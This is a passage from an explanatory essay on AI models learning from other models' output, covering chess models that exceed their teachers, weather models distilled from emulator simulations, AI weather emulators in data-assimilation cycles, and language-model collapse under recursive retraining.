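Much smaller models now perform about as well. The network in *Long-term prediction of ENSO with physics-guided Deep Echo State Networks* (2026) trains in seconds on an ordinary processor and matches or outperforms larger networks. The University of Hawaiʻi (2026) announced a simple model that uses only ocean observations, forecasts up to 15 months ahead and matches or outperforms leading AI methods. A statistical model in NOAA's *CSLIM Forecast Submitted 20260709* (2026) matches complex climate models at leads of less than a year. In 2019, simulated data helped a large, general-purpose network overcome the shortage of observations, but forecasters can now reach similar skill without simulated data.

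### Chess players rated 1000 and a model rated 1500

Nobody can average a knight move and a bishop move, so a student of many chess players must combine their choices in another way. In *Transcendence*, Zhang and Malach trained language models with 50 million parameters on human games from the website Lichess. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. They were not given the board, the rules, the players' ratings or any reward for winning.

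Chess ratings rise as players beat stronger opponents. The researchers trained three models, each only on games by players rated up to a set limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. They estimated each model's rating from 300 games against Stockfish, a conventional chess program, at three levels of difficulty. The models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, well above every player they had learned from. The third model did not exceed its limit of 1500.

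The first two models did this only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how a model chooses among its options. At temperature 1, it picks each move with the probability it has learned. At temperature $\tau$, the probability of a move becomes proportional to $p^{1/\tau}$, where $p$ is the learned probability, so lowering $\tau$ favors likely moves. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, while 30% choose one bad move and 30% another. A model that has learned these proportions plays the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1, about 47% at 0.5 and about 90% at 0.1. At 0.001, the setting Zhang and Malach used, it practically always plays the best move, because it is then acting on a majority vote among the players.

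Without the vote, a perfect imitator can't beat its best teacher. Zhang and Malach proved this for sampling at temperature 1, assuming that all the teachers contribute equally in every position. The imitator reproduces the average of the teachers' move probabilities, so its expected result is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best one. An emulator that minimises squared error averages its teachers' answers during training, but a language model learns the full range of answers and combines them only when it chooses one.

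A single teacher also works if its mistakes are random. If a player finds the right move 60% of the time and otherwise moves at random, the right move is still the most common one in any position, so a model trained on the player's games will choose it when sampled at low temperature.

In real games, the gain came mostly from a few positions. Zhang and Malach used Stockfish to estimate the model's chance of winning after each move. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised this chance by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and if they blunder in different ways, the vote removes most of the blunders.

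Zhang and Malach suggest that the third model failed because better players are less varied. A player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but the same relation doesn't hold between 1500 and 2000. More of the stronger players' error is shared. The data are consistent with this, since moves varied less among players up to 1500 than among the weaker groups. But the researchers could measure variety only in positions that occur often, mainly openings and endings. The study also doesn't rule out that the model, a small network that plays without seeing the board, reached its own limit near 1500.

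The researchers say their result is evidence of removing errors, not of finding solutions beyond human experts. A vote can select only moves that some of the players already make.

### When the majority is wrong

A majority vote fails if most teachers share a misconception. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call the chess effect skill denoising and describe two other ways in which a student can exceed its teachers. They tested all three using text generated by simulated experts about a network of invented facts, which the language models could not have learned in pretraining.

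In the denoising setting, each expert knew a random share of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the trained model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. Typically, 20 experts agree on the right answer, while the other 80 spread their votes over many wrong ones. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to 20%.

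The second way, skill selection, can work even when most people are wrong, if experts write more about what they know. Suppose 90 people share a misconception about a legal question and ten lawyers know the answer. If everyone writes about it equally often, 10% of the statements are right. If each lawyer writes about it 20 times as often as each non-lawyer, 200 of every 290 statements are right, or 69%. Abreu and colleagues tested simulated experts who knew 1% or 10% of the facts and seldom wrote about anything else. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect.

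When people write mostly about what they know, how often they write on a topic is evidence about who is right. A student can use this evidence to avoid an error that most of its teachers share, but the evidence disappears when ignorant people write as much as experts do. Abreu and colleagues tested only settings in which the experts mostly kept to their own subjects, and accuracy fell as the experts strayed from those subjects.

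In the third way, skill generalisation, no single teacher has the whole answer, but several have parts of it. One expert may supply the name of a book's author and another the author's birthplace, so a model that learns from both could work out where the book's author was born. This was much harder. A model with a billion parameters had learned nearly all the separate facts but answered only 34% of such combined questions correctly, against 20% for a simple statistical shortcut. Rewording the training text raised this to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, such as the author's name, each step needed only a fact that some expert had supplied, and the model answered more than 60% correctly.

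## A weather model trained on 11,000 years of another AI's weather

El Niño forecasters turned to climate simulators because the real ocean provides only one winter a year to learn from. Predicting the weather a month ahead involves a similar shortage of data, which Martin and colleagues tried to make up for with weather generated by an AI model. They call the method long-range distillation. To their knowledge, nobody had trained an AI weather model on another AI model's output before.

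An ordinary emulator takes more than a hundred steps to forecast week four, and its errors build up along the way. A network that forecasts week four directly avoids those steps, but 40 years of ERA5 data are too few to train it without overfitting, which means fitting the details of the training examples so closely that forecasts of new cases get worse.

### From one emulator to the next

The teacher model is an emulator called DLESyM (Deep Learning Earth System Model), which was trained on ERA5 and advances in six-hour steps. It tracks eight atmospheric variables and one ocean variable, sea surface temperature. The researchers started runs from ERA5 states between 2008 and 2016 and simulated 90 years in each. The runs produced about 18,000 years of weather in four hours on 96 Nvidia H100 processors.

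About 14% of the runs became unstable, and the researchers discarded them. This adds a little grounding from outside DLESyM, because they already knew that the real climate doesn't break down. But the filter can't detect a run that is stable and wrong. Of the remaining 15,000 years or so, they used about 11,000 for training and the rest for validation. They assigned each run entirely to one set, so the student was never validated on a run it had partly trained on.

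The student is a diffusion model with 149 million parameters. According to ECMWF's *NvidiaDistill*, the team's entry page for a forecasting contest, the student starts from four days of daily averages. From these it generates one possible average for days 25 to 31, and repeating this with different random noise gives an ensemble. The researchers trained separate students for day 7 and for the average of days 70 to 98. One step by the student replaces 126 DLESyM steps for the four-week forecast and 392 for the twelve-week forecast.

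### Why simulated years can help

DLESyM's simulations contain no measurements beyond those in ERA5. The extra years can still help, because the student's task differs from the teacher's. DLESyM had to learn what happens in the next six hours, and 40 years of ERA5 contain about 58,000 six-hour steps. The student has to learn how today's weather affects the average a month later. Neighbouring days provide nearly the same example of this relationship, and 40 years contain only 480 months.

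A toy model shows how large the benefit can be. Suppose the temperature in some place departs from normal by $x_t$ on day $t$, and

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + \text{random noise}, \qquad a = 0.9.$$

Today's departure then affects the temperature 28 days later by a factor of $a^{28}$, or about 0.05. A forecaster with 1,000 days of records could estimate that factor directly by comparing each day with the one 28 days later, but the typical error would be about 0.10, twice the size of the effect. The same records give the daily factor $a$ with a typical error of only 0.014. Raising that estimate of $a$ to the 28th power gives the 28-day factor with a typical error of about 0.02.

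In the toy model, raising the daily factor to the 28th power gives the 28-day factor. The atmosphere has no such formula, but a long simulation does the equivalent. A student trained on enough days simulated with the toy model's fitted daily rule would arrive at the better estimate of the 28-day factor without any new measurements.

The benefit depends on the daily rule having the right form. If the real temperature also depended on heat stored deep in the ocean, which the rule leaves out, every simulated month would be wrong in the same way, and simulating more years would not help.

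### Forecasting the teacher's own weather

Martin and colleagues first tested whether the students could forecast DLESyM's weather. They treated a new DLESyM run as the truth, added errors to its states, and started both teacher and student from these altered states. They sized the errors so that a single DLESyM forecast was as wrong after seven days as an HRES forecast of the real weather. This required starting errors about three times as large as HRES's error after six hours, because errors grow too slowly in AI weather models.

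For week-4 temperature, training on 11,000 years instead of 40 lowered the CRPS by 14%. The 40-year student began to overfit after about 15,000 training steps, while the 11,000-year student showed no sign of overfitting in 156,000 steps.

The returns diminished as the dataset grew, and the scores did not follow the power law that researchers have found for language models. The paper suggests that the simulations may already cover nearly everything DLESyM's climate can do, or that the student, whose size the researchers kept fixed, may be too small to use more data. A version of the paper from October 2026 adds that training on 40 randomly drawn years produced a better student than training on 100 consecutive years. Consecutive years share slowly changing conditions, such as the state of the ocean, so they probably contain fewer independent examples.

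At the two longer lead times, the student's score came within 3 to 7% of the teacher's. Some gap is expected because DLESyM generated the "truth" in this test and is therefore a perfect model of it, while the student only approximates DLESyM. But the gap is small partly because little is predictable at this range. The researchers also scored a probabilistic climatology, whose ensemble is the weather on the same date in 20 other years. The table gives the CRPS for near-surface temperature in kelvin, and lower is better.

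| Lead time and region | Teacher | Student | Climatology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks, land | 1.15 | 1.18 | 1.16 |
| 4 weeks, ocean | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 4 weeks, tropical ocean | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 12 weeks, land | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 12 weeks, ocean | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 12 weeks, tropical ocean | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

Over land, the student did no better than climatology, even in the world it had trained on. Over the tropical ocean, where temperatures change slowly, it kept roughly three quarters of the teacher's advantage over climatology at four weeks but only about a quarter at twelve. These fractions come from rounded scores.

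The student model outperformed its teacher, DLESyM, at seven days. DLESyM is deterministic, so a given starting state always leads to the same forecast. Errors in the starting state carry into the forecast, and adding further small errors to make an ensemble only spreads the forecasts around the wrong state. The student generates a range of outcomes that could follow from weather like today's, and small errors in the starting state hardly change that range. They raised the student's error in the height of the 500 hPa pressure level by only about 2.5 m. A single DLESyM forecast from a starting state with such errors was wrong by about 53 m.

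When both models received the exact starting state, DLESyM's forecast was perfect and the student's was not. The student's advantage therefore came from representing uncertainty, not from a more accurate model of how the atmosphere evolves. Martin and colleagues say that DLESyM could gain the same benefit from a probabilistic design or an ensemble of several versions of its network.

They could also adjust how widely the student's forecasts spread. During training, the student learned the distribution of outcomes $x$ given the present weather $c$, and also the distribution when it was not told the present weather. It can then sample from a blend of the two, with a density proportional to

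$$p(x \mid c)^{w}\, p(x)^{1-w}.$$

At $w = 0$, the student does not use the present weather and generates its climatology. The ensemble narrows as $w$ rises. The best score came at $w = 1$, the ordinary forecast, where the ensemble's spread also matched its typical error. DLESyM's ensembles were too narrow at every size of starting error the researchers tried.

### Forecasting the real weather

DLESyM's climate differs from the real one, so the researchers adapted the student in three ways. They shifted ERA5's values by the average difference between the two climates, so that the student received inputs like those it had trained on. They then fine-tuned some of its layers on ERA5 data from 1980 to 2016, at a tenth of the original learning rate, and froze the rest to limit overfitting. Finally, they ran the student on the preceding 20 years, measured its average error for each time of year,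 and subtracted that error from its new forecasts. They applied this last correction to ECMWF's forecasts too.

The test covered week-4 near-surface temperature from 2018 to 2022, with ERA5 as the reference. The October 2026 version of the paper adds separate scores for land and ocean, and a much simpler student, a linear inverse model. The table shows how much each method improved on probabilistic climatology, as a percentage of climatology's CRPS. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

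| Forecast | Land | Ocean |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's physics-based ensemble | −0.7 | +10.9* |
| Diffusion student, trained on DLESyM, then ERA5 | −2.9 | +6.1* |
| Same network, trained on ERA5 only | −6.8* | +2.8* |
| Linear model, DLESyM and ERA5 together | +2.5 | +7.4* |
| Linear model, ERA5 only | +2.2 | +2.8* |
| Linear model, DLESyM only | −0.2 | +0.4 |

Pretraining the diffusion network on DLESyM output improved its score by about 4 percentage points over land and 3 over the ocean. The network's design stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the synthetic data helped it forecast real weather. The network still trailed ECMWF, most clearly over the ocean, though its global average score came close to ECMWF's in the first version of the paper, from December 2025. Over land as a whole, neither beat a forecast based on the record of the past 20 years.

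The linear model describes each weather map as a mixture of up to 500 fixed patterns. It predicts the mixture four weeks later by multiplying the present one by a matrix:

$$z_{\text{later}} = G\,z_{\text{now}}.$$

With 500 patterns, $G$ has 250,000 entries, but the ERA5 training years contain fewer than 2,000 weeks to estimate them from. The simulated years let the researchers estimate the effects of many more patterns on one another. The patterns came from ERA5, and they captured 93% of the variation in DLESyM's weather, the same share as in ERA5 data kept out of training.

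The three linear models separate the contributions of real and simulated data better than the diffusion student does. A linear model whose $G$ was estimated from thousands of years of DLESyM's weather and no real weather was no better than climatology. Adding DLESyM's weather to the ERA5 data raised the improvement over the ocean from 2.8% to 7.4% but made little difference over land. The simulated data were therefore useful mainly as a supplement to real data that could correct them.

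The combined linear model also scored higher than the far more complex diffusion student. This may be partly because the researchers took the linear model's ensemble spread from past years' weather, which makes it hard for the model to do much worse than climatology.

Researchers can also get around the short record without simulating anything. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a network only on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2018. It predicts a compressed description of the next week's weather, leaving out details that nobody could forecast, and then predicts later weeks from that description. In forecasts from December 2023 to November 2025, the correlation between its predicted and actual temperatures over land was 0.24 in week five and 0.23 in week six, compared with 0.20 and 0.18 for ECMWF's ensemble average. ECMWF had higher correlations for temperature in week three and for rainfall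 in every week from three to six.

Martin and colleagues' test used different years and scores, so the two AI models can't be ranked. But some of the trouble with training on ERA5 evidently comes from making a network predict every detail of the map, and generating more years of weather would not change that.

### A student that hardly learned

Martin and colleagues also describe an early version of the student that failed. They divided the possible temperatures into five ranges, each equally common in the preceding 20 years, and trained a network to predict the probability of each range. Even with 11,000 years of data, it learned very little. On new DLESyM weather, it did worse than a network trained only on ERA5, even though the ERA5 network had trained on a different climate.

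The likely cause is that an untrained network of this kind gives each range a probability of about 20%, which already matches climatology. Weather four weeks ahead is so hard to predict that training barely moves the network from this starting point. The researchers think the ERA5 network did better because it could overfit to its smaller dataset and gain some skill in the process. Fine-tuning the failed network on ERA5 gave the same result as training on ERA5 from the start.

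Training first on seven-day forecasts, where the signal is stronger, improved the four-week ones. The diffusion model avoids the problem because it learns by removing noise from weather maps, which teaches it about the structure of weather even when the outcome is hard to forecast. The researchers present these as informal trials, but the failure shows that a huge synthetic dataset is of no use to a model whose training method can't extract the signal.

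### The teacher's weak El Niño

How well the student forecasts real weather also depends on DLESyM, which simulates a weaker El Niño than the real one. Martin and colleagues say DLESyM probably misses important parts of both El Niño and the Madden–Julian Oscillation because it has only one ocean variable. These slow patterns are among the main sources of predictability a month or more ahead, so the student was trained on poor examples of some of the most useful signals. Fine-tuning on ERA5 can correct some of this, but ERA5 contains few El Niños.

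The team says on ECMWF's contest page that it hopes to train later students on newer emulators, such as SamudrACE or the second version of DLESyM. Another 11,000 years from the present teacher would probably help less, because the returns are diminishing and every new year would contain the same weak El Niño.

The study also has only one step from AI to AI. DLESyM learned from ERA5, and the student learned from DLESyM's output. Nobody then retrained DLESyM on the student's forecasts, which would be difficult because the student produces a single weekly average and DLESyM needs states six hours apart. The results therefore can't show whether weather models would get worse over many generations, as language models can when they are repeatedly retrained on their own text.

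### Other students of AI weather models

Two projects from 2026 trained new networks on the output of AI weather models, and both also stopped after one generation. In the first, Yang, Briant and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Distillation for Efficient Weather Ensembles*, wanted a faster copy of GenCast. GenCast runs its network 39 times for each 12-hour step, and their student runs once. They trained it to minimise

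$$\lVert \text{student's ensemble average} - \text{ERA5} \rVert + \beta\, D(\text{student}, \text{GenCast}),$$

where $D$ measures how far the student's range of forecasts is from GenCast's, and $\beta$ sets how much that counts. They included the ERA5 term because a student trained only to match its teacher inherits the teacher's errors along with its skill.

The student matched or beat GenCast on key measures and predicted the track of Typhoon Nanmadol more accurately, but the global test used only 12 starting dates in late 2022, and the typhoon was a single case. Two older distillation methods, whose only training target was GenCast's output, produced ensembles that were too narrow. They also differ from the new method in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the ERA5 term helped.

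That term also gave the student no observations that GenCast lacked, since both trained on ERA5 from 1979 to 2018. But it directly rewards an accurate ensemble average, which GenCast's training does not. This may explain the cases where the student has a lower RMSE than GenCast.

In the second project, *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators*, Manshausen, Brenowitz and colleagues (2026) used synthetic data for a narrower task, and they credit Martin and colleagues with the idea. They started from cBottle, a diffusion model trained on ERA5 and on output from the ICON simulator. cBottle generates a complete state of the atmosphere from the sea surface temperature, the date and the time of day, without needing the previous state. They used it to generate states for every third hour from 1940 to 2017, then trained a small student on the surface temperatures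 south of 65°S.

Training the student on ERA5 would have made overfitting more likely. In ERA5, the temperature map at 15:00 is nearly the same as the one at 12:00. cBottle generates each map separately, so two maps for neighbouring hours can show quite different weather, and the same 78 years provide many more independent examples.

When Manshausen and colleagues warmed the sea surface by 2 degrees, the student responded more realistically than its teacher, cBottle, in one respect. cBottle wrongly cooled the land in Antarctica, an error like the one Clark and colleagues found in ACE2-SHiELD. The student warmed everywhere, but only slightly, which may still be far from the correct amount. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The student has a smaller network and handles only one variable, so it may have been unable to reproduce whatever caused the cooling in cBottle, but the difference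 could also be chance.

The student was less successful at its intended task of estimating how probable a given temperature map is. In March 2022, Antarctica had a heatwave that peaked at 39 °C above normal for the time of year, one of the most extreme on record. The student assigned that day's map about the same probability as a map of an ordinary March day.

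## Weather models that run on their own forecasts, corrected by observations

Most AI weather models start each forecast from an analysis that a physics-based model helped to make. Forecast centres produce these analyses in a cycle, starting each six-hour forecast from the corrected version of the previous one. Several research groups have replaced the physics-based model in this cycle with a neural network, which then takes its own output as input four times a day. DLESyM also ran on its own output in its long runs, some of which became unstable. Unlike in those runs, observations correct the state at every step of the cycle.

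### How much correction is enough

A one-line model gives the condition for staying close to the real weather. Suppose the error $e$ in the estimated state grows by a factor $a$ during each forecast, and observations then remove a share $K$ of it. After the next cycle, the error is

$$e_{n+1} = (1-K)\,a\,e_n.$$

The error shrinks only if $(1-K)a$ is below 1, so with $a = 1.5$, $K$ must exceed one third. The error falls by 10% per cycle if $K$ is 0.4, but if $K$ is 0.3, it grows by 5% per cycle and is seven times as large after ten days.

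The value of 1.5 is invented for illustration. Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) write in *HealDA* that weather forecast errors roughly double each day. For a six-hour cycle, that makes $a$ about 1.19, so $K$ would have to exceed 16%.

In real systems, observations contain errors and every forecast adds new ones, so the total error levels off instead of disappearing. If each cycle adds an error of size $r$, the total settles at $r/(1-(1-K)a)$. With $a = 1.5$, that is $4r$ when $K$ is 0.5 and $10r$ when $K$ is 0.4, so a cycle can be stable and still inaccurate. Error growth also has a limit, because an estimate can't get much worse than a weather map from a random day.

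Both $a$ and $K$ also differ from one variable to another. A barometer reading directly corrects the forecast surface pressure at one place. It can correct the forecast wind 5 km above only if the system has a good estimate of how that wind and the surface pressure are related.

### Learned models with only barometers to guide them

In *Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models*, Slivinski, Whitaker and colleagues (2024) tested machine-learning weather models that ran on their own forecasts, corrected by observations. Every six hours from 29 August 2021, they fed in real surface-pressure readings from around the world and no other observations. They ran each model for two months or until it broke down. The test is hard but fair, since earlier work had shown that a physics-based model can use surface pressure alone to produce an analysis about as accurate as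 a modern three- or four-day forecast.

They used an ensemble Kalman filter, which runs many slightly different forecasts, here 80, and uses the way variables vary together across them to spread each correction. If forecasts with higher pressure at a station also tend to have a higher 500 hPa level above it, a high barometer reading makes the filter raise both.

Suppose the forecast has a typical error of 1 hPa in surface pressure and 10 m in the height of the 500 hPa level, and the two errors have a correlation of 0.9. The barometer also has a typical error of 1 hPa. If the ensemble shows the correct correlation, one reading removes about 23% of the height error. If the ensemble wrongly shows a correlation of 0.1, the filter adjusts the height much less and removes about 4%. With errors that double every day, only the first system meets the 16% condition.

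Slivinski and colleagues tested three pure emulators (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and SFNO) and two versions of NeuralGCM, a hybrid that solves equations for the large-scale flow and uses a network for smaller processes. For comparison, they ran the UFS, the physics-based model of the US weather agency NOAA, on a grid of about 100 km. The table shows errors in the height of the 500 hPa level over the Northern Hemisphere, with ERA5 as the reference. Ranges mark places where the paper reports two different values.

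| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| UFS (physics-based) | Stable |
| NeuralGCM, stochastic version | Stable, with errors 20 to 40% larger than the UFS's |
| NeuralGCM, deterministic version | More accurate than the UFS at first, then diverged within two weeks |
| SFNO | About as accurate as stochastic NeuralGCM, then diverged within four weeks |
| Pangu-Weather | Rapidly growing errors, then diverged within four weeks |
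| GraphCast | Rapidly growing errors, then diverged within two weeks |
| GraphCast with a filter for small-scale noise | Stable, with errors two to three times the UFS's |

In the pure emulators, noise at the scale of single grid cells grew in the corrections from cycle to cycle until the models diverged. Smoothing the corrections before GraphCast received them stopped the noise. But GraphCast's estimates were then only about as good as climatology, and their errors were still growing after 60 days, so the noise was not the main problem. GraphCast still matched the pressure readings about as well as the UFS did, and its large errors were in the variables that nobody was measuring.

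Slivinski and colleagues trace this to how emulators respond to small changes. They corrected one ensemble with a single pressure reading in the North Pacific, left another uncorrected, and compared the two six hours later. In the UFS, the correction sent out a gravity wave, a ripple through the air that helps restore the balance between pressure and wind. SFNO produced a weak wave and GraphCast produced none. In both emulators, the correction's effect was also too strong and reached too high.

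An emulator that incorrectly predicts how a small error develops will produce 80 forecasts with the wrong relationships between variables. In GraphCast, the correlation between surface pressure and the height of the 500 hPa level soon became too weak, as in the example with 0.1. Low forecast error doesn't guarantee correct correlations, because a network can predict typical weather well and still respond wrongly to a small disturbance.

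### Cycles that stayed stable

Emulators have done better with more kinds of observations. *Ensemble data assimilation to diagnose AI-based weather prediction models* (Kotsuki, Shiraishi and Okazaki, 2025) tested a coarse version of ClimaX, a network from Microsoft. When the emulator ran only on its own output from January 2017, it produced impossible weather by May, including extreme cold over the Pacific. When it was corrected with simulated weather-balloon readings every six hours, it stayed close to the real weather for the whole year. But when the researchers let each reading influence places too far away, its forecasts diverged after September.

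Differences between ClimaX's ensemble members grew more slowly than they would in a physics-based model. The filter uses those differences to estimate how uncertain the forecast is, so slow growth can lead it to give the forecast too much weight, even though it also lowers $a$. In the earlier example of the town, the thermometer got four fifths of the weight because the forecast's typical error was 2 degrees. If the ensemble members differed by only half a degree, the thermometer would get one fifth, and most of the forecast's error would remain. Researchers therefore widen the ensemble artificially after each correction, and ClimaX needed more widening than physics-based models do.

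Takeshima, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Artificial Intelligence and Data Assimilation*, moved on to real observations with ClimaX-LETKF. The system uses 20 ensemble members and assimilates wind, temperature, humidity and surface pressure from balloons, aircraft, ships, land stations and satellite-derived wind data. It ran stably through 2016 and 2017, although the same neural network can't run for a year without observations.

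Stability depended on how the researchers widened the ensemble. Stretching the differences that remained after each correction led to sudden rises in error. Blending in the differences from before the correction worked better, and the best blend took 90% from before and 10% from after. Takeshima and colleagues think this is because corrections leave the simulated atmosphere slightly out of balance, which a physics-based model can largely repair during the next forecast but ClimaX can't.

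ClimaX-LETKF shows that a stable cycle is possible, but its accuracy is harder to judge. Its grid cells are about 600 km wide at the equator, and Takeshima and colleagues did not run a physics-based model in the same system for comparison. Temperature errors were largest at high southern latitudes, where observations are scarce. For wind, grid cells with more observations tended to have smaller errors (correlations between −0.40 and −0.45), as the one-line model would predict, though some regions are also easier to forecast than others.

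Toedtli, Ahijevych and colleagues reported the most favourable result in November 2026, in *Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*. They divided the work between two models. MPAS, a physics-based model, produced the main forecast, and GraphCast ran the 20-member ensemble that determined how observations should correct it. For comparison, they also ran the system with MPAS in both roles. Each version ran for a month, with observations that included balloon, aircraft, surface pressure and satellite microwave measurements.

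GraphCast's ensemble kept about the same spread as MPAS's without extra widening. Its six-hour forecasts were as accurate as those of the all-MPAS version or slightly better, except near the top of GraphCast's atmosphere. Small-scale noise did not build up. Toedtli and colleagues call the earlier divergence "the exception rather than the norm".

This shows that GraphCast can estimate the relationships between variables well enough for a realistic system, but not that it could run the cycle alone. After every correction, the researchers re-centred GraphCast's ensemble on the analysis based on MPAS, so GraphCast's errors in the average state could not accumulate. Slivinski and colleagues used neither this re-centring nor the additional observations, and nobody has tested which of the two made the difference. Toedtli and colleagues acknowledge that limiting GraphCast's role may have contributed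 to the good result, and they propose using it for the main forecast next.

### Estimating the weather without a previous forecast

HealDA, from a team at NVIDIA, NOAA and the research organisation MITRE, avoids the loop by using no earlier forecast as input. It estimates the state of the atmosphere in under a second from about 10 million measurements taken over a 24-hour window. The measurements come from satellite microwave instruments, satellite navigation signals bent by the atmosphere, balloons, aircraft, buoys and satellite-derived winds. An error in one estimate can't carry over to the next, but HealDA also lacks the information that a forecast would carry forward from older observations.

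Gupta and colleagues trained HealDA to reproduce ERA5, so its training data still came partly from a simulator. HealDA's estimates of the height of the 500 hPa level typically differ from ERA5 by about 5 m, compared with about 2.5 m for the analyses from which HRES starts. Near the surface, the two figures are much closer. Gupta and colleagues caution that the difference between HRES's analyses and ERA5 probably understates ERA5's true error, because both use much of the same data and similar software.

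Existing AI weather models lost less than one day of lead time when their forecasts started from HealDA's estimates instead of ERA5. This fits the rule that errors double daily, since doubling the starting error should reduce lead time by about a day.

Other systems forecast directly from observations. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) describes an improved version of one such system, Aardvark, whose CRPS was 71% worse than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at day one and 9 to 17% worse by day ten.

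ECMWF's AIFS-DOP also removes the simulator from the training target. Its developers trained it on observations alone, without ERA5 or any other reanalysis. Earlier ECMWF models of this kind learn by predicting the next set of observations from the present one. To do that well, a network has to learn how different measurements are related and how the weather develops.

According to ECMWF's *Machine learning opens new opportunities for global reanalysis*, AIFS-DOP reconstructed the weather of 1981 to 2022 on a grid of about 112 km in a single working day. It used satellite and conventional observations from the 30 hours before each analysis time. ECMWF checked the result against observations that neither AIFS-DOP nor ERA5 had used. Errors in upper-level winds were close to ERA5's at the same resolution, and errors in some surface variables were between those of ERA5 and its predecessor, ERA-Interim.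 The reconstruction is too humid in some very dry regions and makes hurricanes too weak.

AIFS-DOP came close to the quality of ERA5 for some variables without the simulator, whereas GraphCast learned from ERA5, which already combined a simulator with observations. Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* that ERA5 uses less than 5% of the available observations, so networks trained on observations could in principle go further.

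Networks trained on observations can also forecast. In *AI-DOP*, Boucher, Alexe and colleagues compared June 2022 forecasts from GraphDOP, an older ECMWF model of this type, with those from the centre's physics-based model, using observations as the reference. For temperature near the ground in the northern extratropics, GraphDOP's error was 1.8 K at short range, against 2.4 K for the physics-based model, and it stayed lower until day four. Higher up, the two models were about equal for the first 24 to 36 hours, then GraphDOP's errors grew faster. Its errors were larger in winter. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) reports that a version of the centre's AI forecasting system trained only on observations now runs daily in real time.

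### Feeding back states is not retraining

In all the cycles above, the network stays the same and only its input changes. Retraining changes the network:

$$\text{feeding back states:}\quad x_{n+1} = f_\theta(x_n) + \text{correction from observations}$$

$$\text{retraining:}\quad \theta_{n+1} = \text{weights after training on output from } f_{\theta_n}$$

Here $x$ is the state of the atmosphere and $\theta$ the network's weights. If a cycle goes wrong, its operators can discard the state and restart from a better analysis, because the cycle hasn't changed the weights. But if retraining makes the network lose the ability to forecast a rare kind of storm, a better analysis won't restore that ability. Its developers have to go back to an older copy or train it again on data that contain such storms.

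Seo, Brenowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting*, use observations to improve AI forecasts without changing the networks' weights. Networks trained on ERA5 forecast less accurately when they start from another centre's analysis or from HealDA's, partly because those states differ from the ones in their training data. The researchers adjust the state from six hours before the forecast starts, run the network forward, and compare its output with observations from the start time and six hours later. They repeat this until the match improves. The method recovered much of the lost short-range accuracy in five AI models, although a live forecast would have to wait for the later observations.

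Language models also have both kinds of loop, though this parallel is an inference. When a coding assistant writes a program, runs it and reads the error message, it is feeding back states, because the program and the error message become part of its next input while its weights stay the same. If developers later train a new model on the assistant's programs, they are retraining.

As in the weather cycles, new information in retraining plausibly has to remove errors faster than the loop adds them. This raises the question of how much real data a retrained language model needs, but the threshold of one third doesn't carry over, because $K$ is a share of the error removed, not a share of the data. A few well-placed barometers can remove more error than thousands crowded into one city.

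What the new information covers also matters. GraphCast matched the barometer readings while its estimates of the upper atmosphere went wrong, and a model retrained on programs that pass a set of tests could likewise get worse at whatever the tests leave out. Accuracy in a single round is also a poor guide to how a model will perform over many rounds. The deterministic version of NeuralGCM began as a better model than the UFS but diverged within two weeks.

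The physical causes of the failures, such as errors in gravity waves and the rate at which the atmosphere amplifies errors, don't apply to retrained language models. Even a perfect weather model needs a steady supply of observations, because tiny errors in its starting state grow by themselves. A language model doesn't get worse at arithmetic without retraining, though its knowledge of current events goes out of date.

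The two loops would also merge if developers trained the next generation of emulators on analyses that an emulator had helped to make. Errors in those analyses would then affect the new emulators' weights. How serious this was would depend on how well observations had corrected the analyses. ECMWF expects ERA5 and ERA6, both made with a physics-based model, to remain the main source of training data for leading AI weather models.

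## Language models retrained on their own text, with and without real data

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of repeatedly retraining a language model on its own output. Most later work on model collapse stems from their result.

The researchers started with OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a continuation for each block of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. These continuations formed an artificial dataset as large as the original, and they fine-tuned the next model on it. They continued for nine generations and repeated the experiment five times.

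OPT-125m's perplexity on real Wikipedia text was 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. Later generations trained only on generated text had perplexities 20 to 28 points higher than this, which is clearly worse but still much better than the model before fine-tuning.

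In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, and perplexity rose only slightly. These models made ten passes through the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the original articles.

The text itself deteriorated more visibly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Such repetition was common, so the researchers tried penalising it, but this made the results worse, doubling perplexity compared with the original experiment.

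Generating the text with beam search probably sped up the decline, because beam search looks for the most likely continuation and so leaves out unusual ones. A similar preference for likely moves helped the chess models in *Transcendence* by removing blunders. But nobody trained a second chess model on the first one's games, which would have lacked any moves the first model never played.

### Why rare events disappear first

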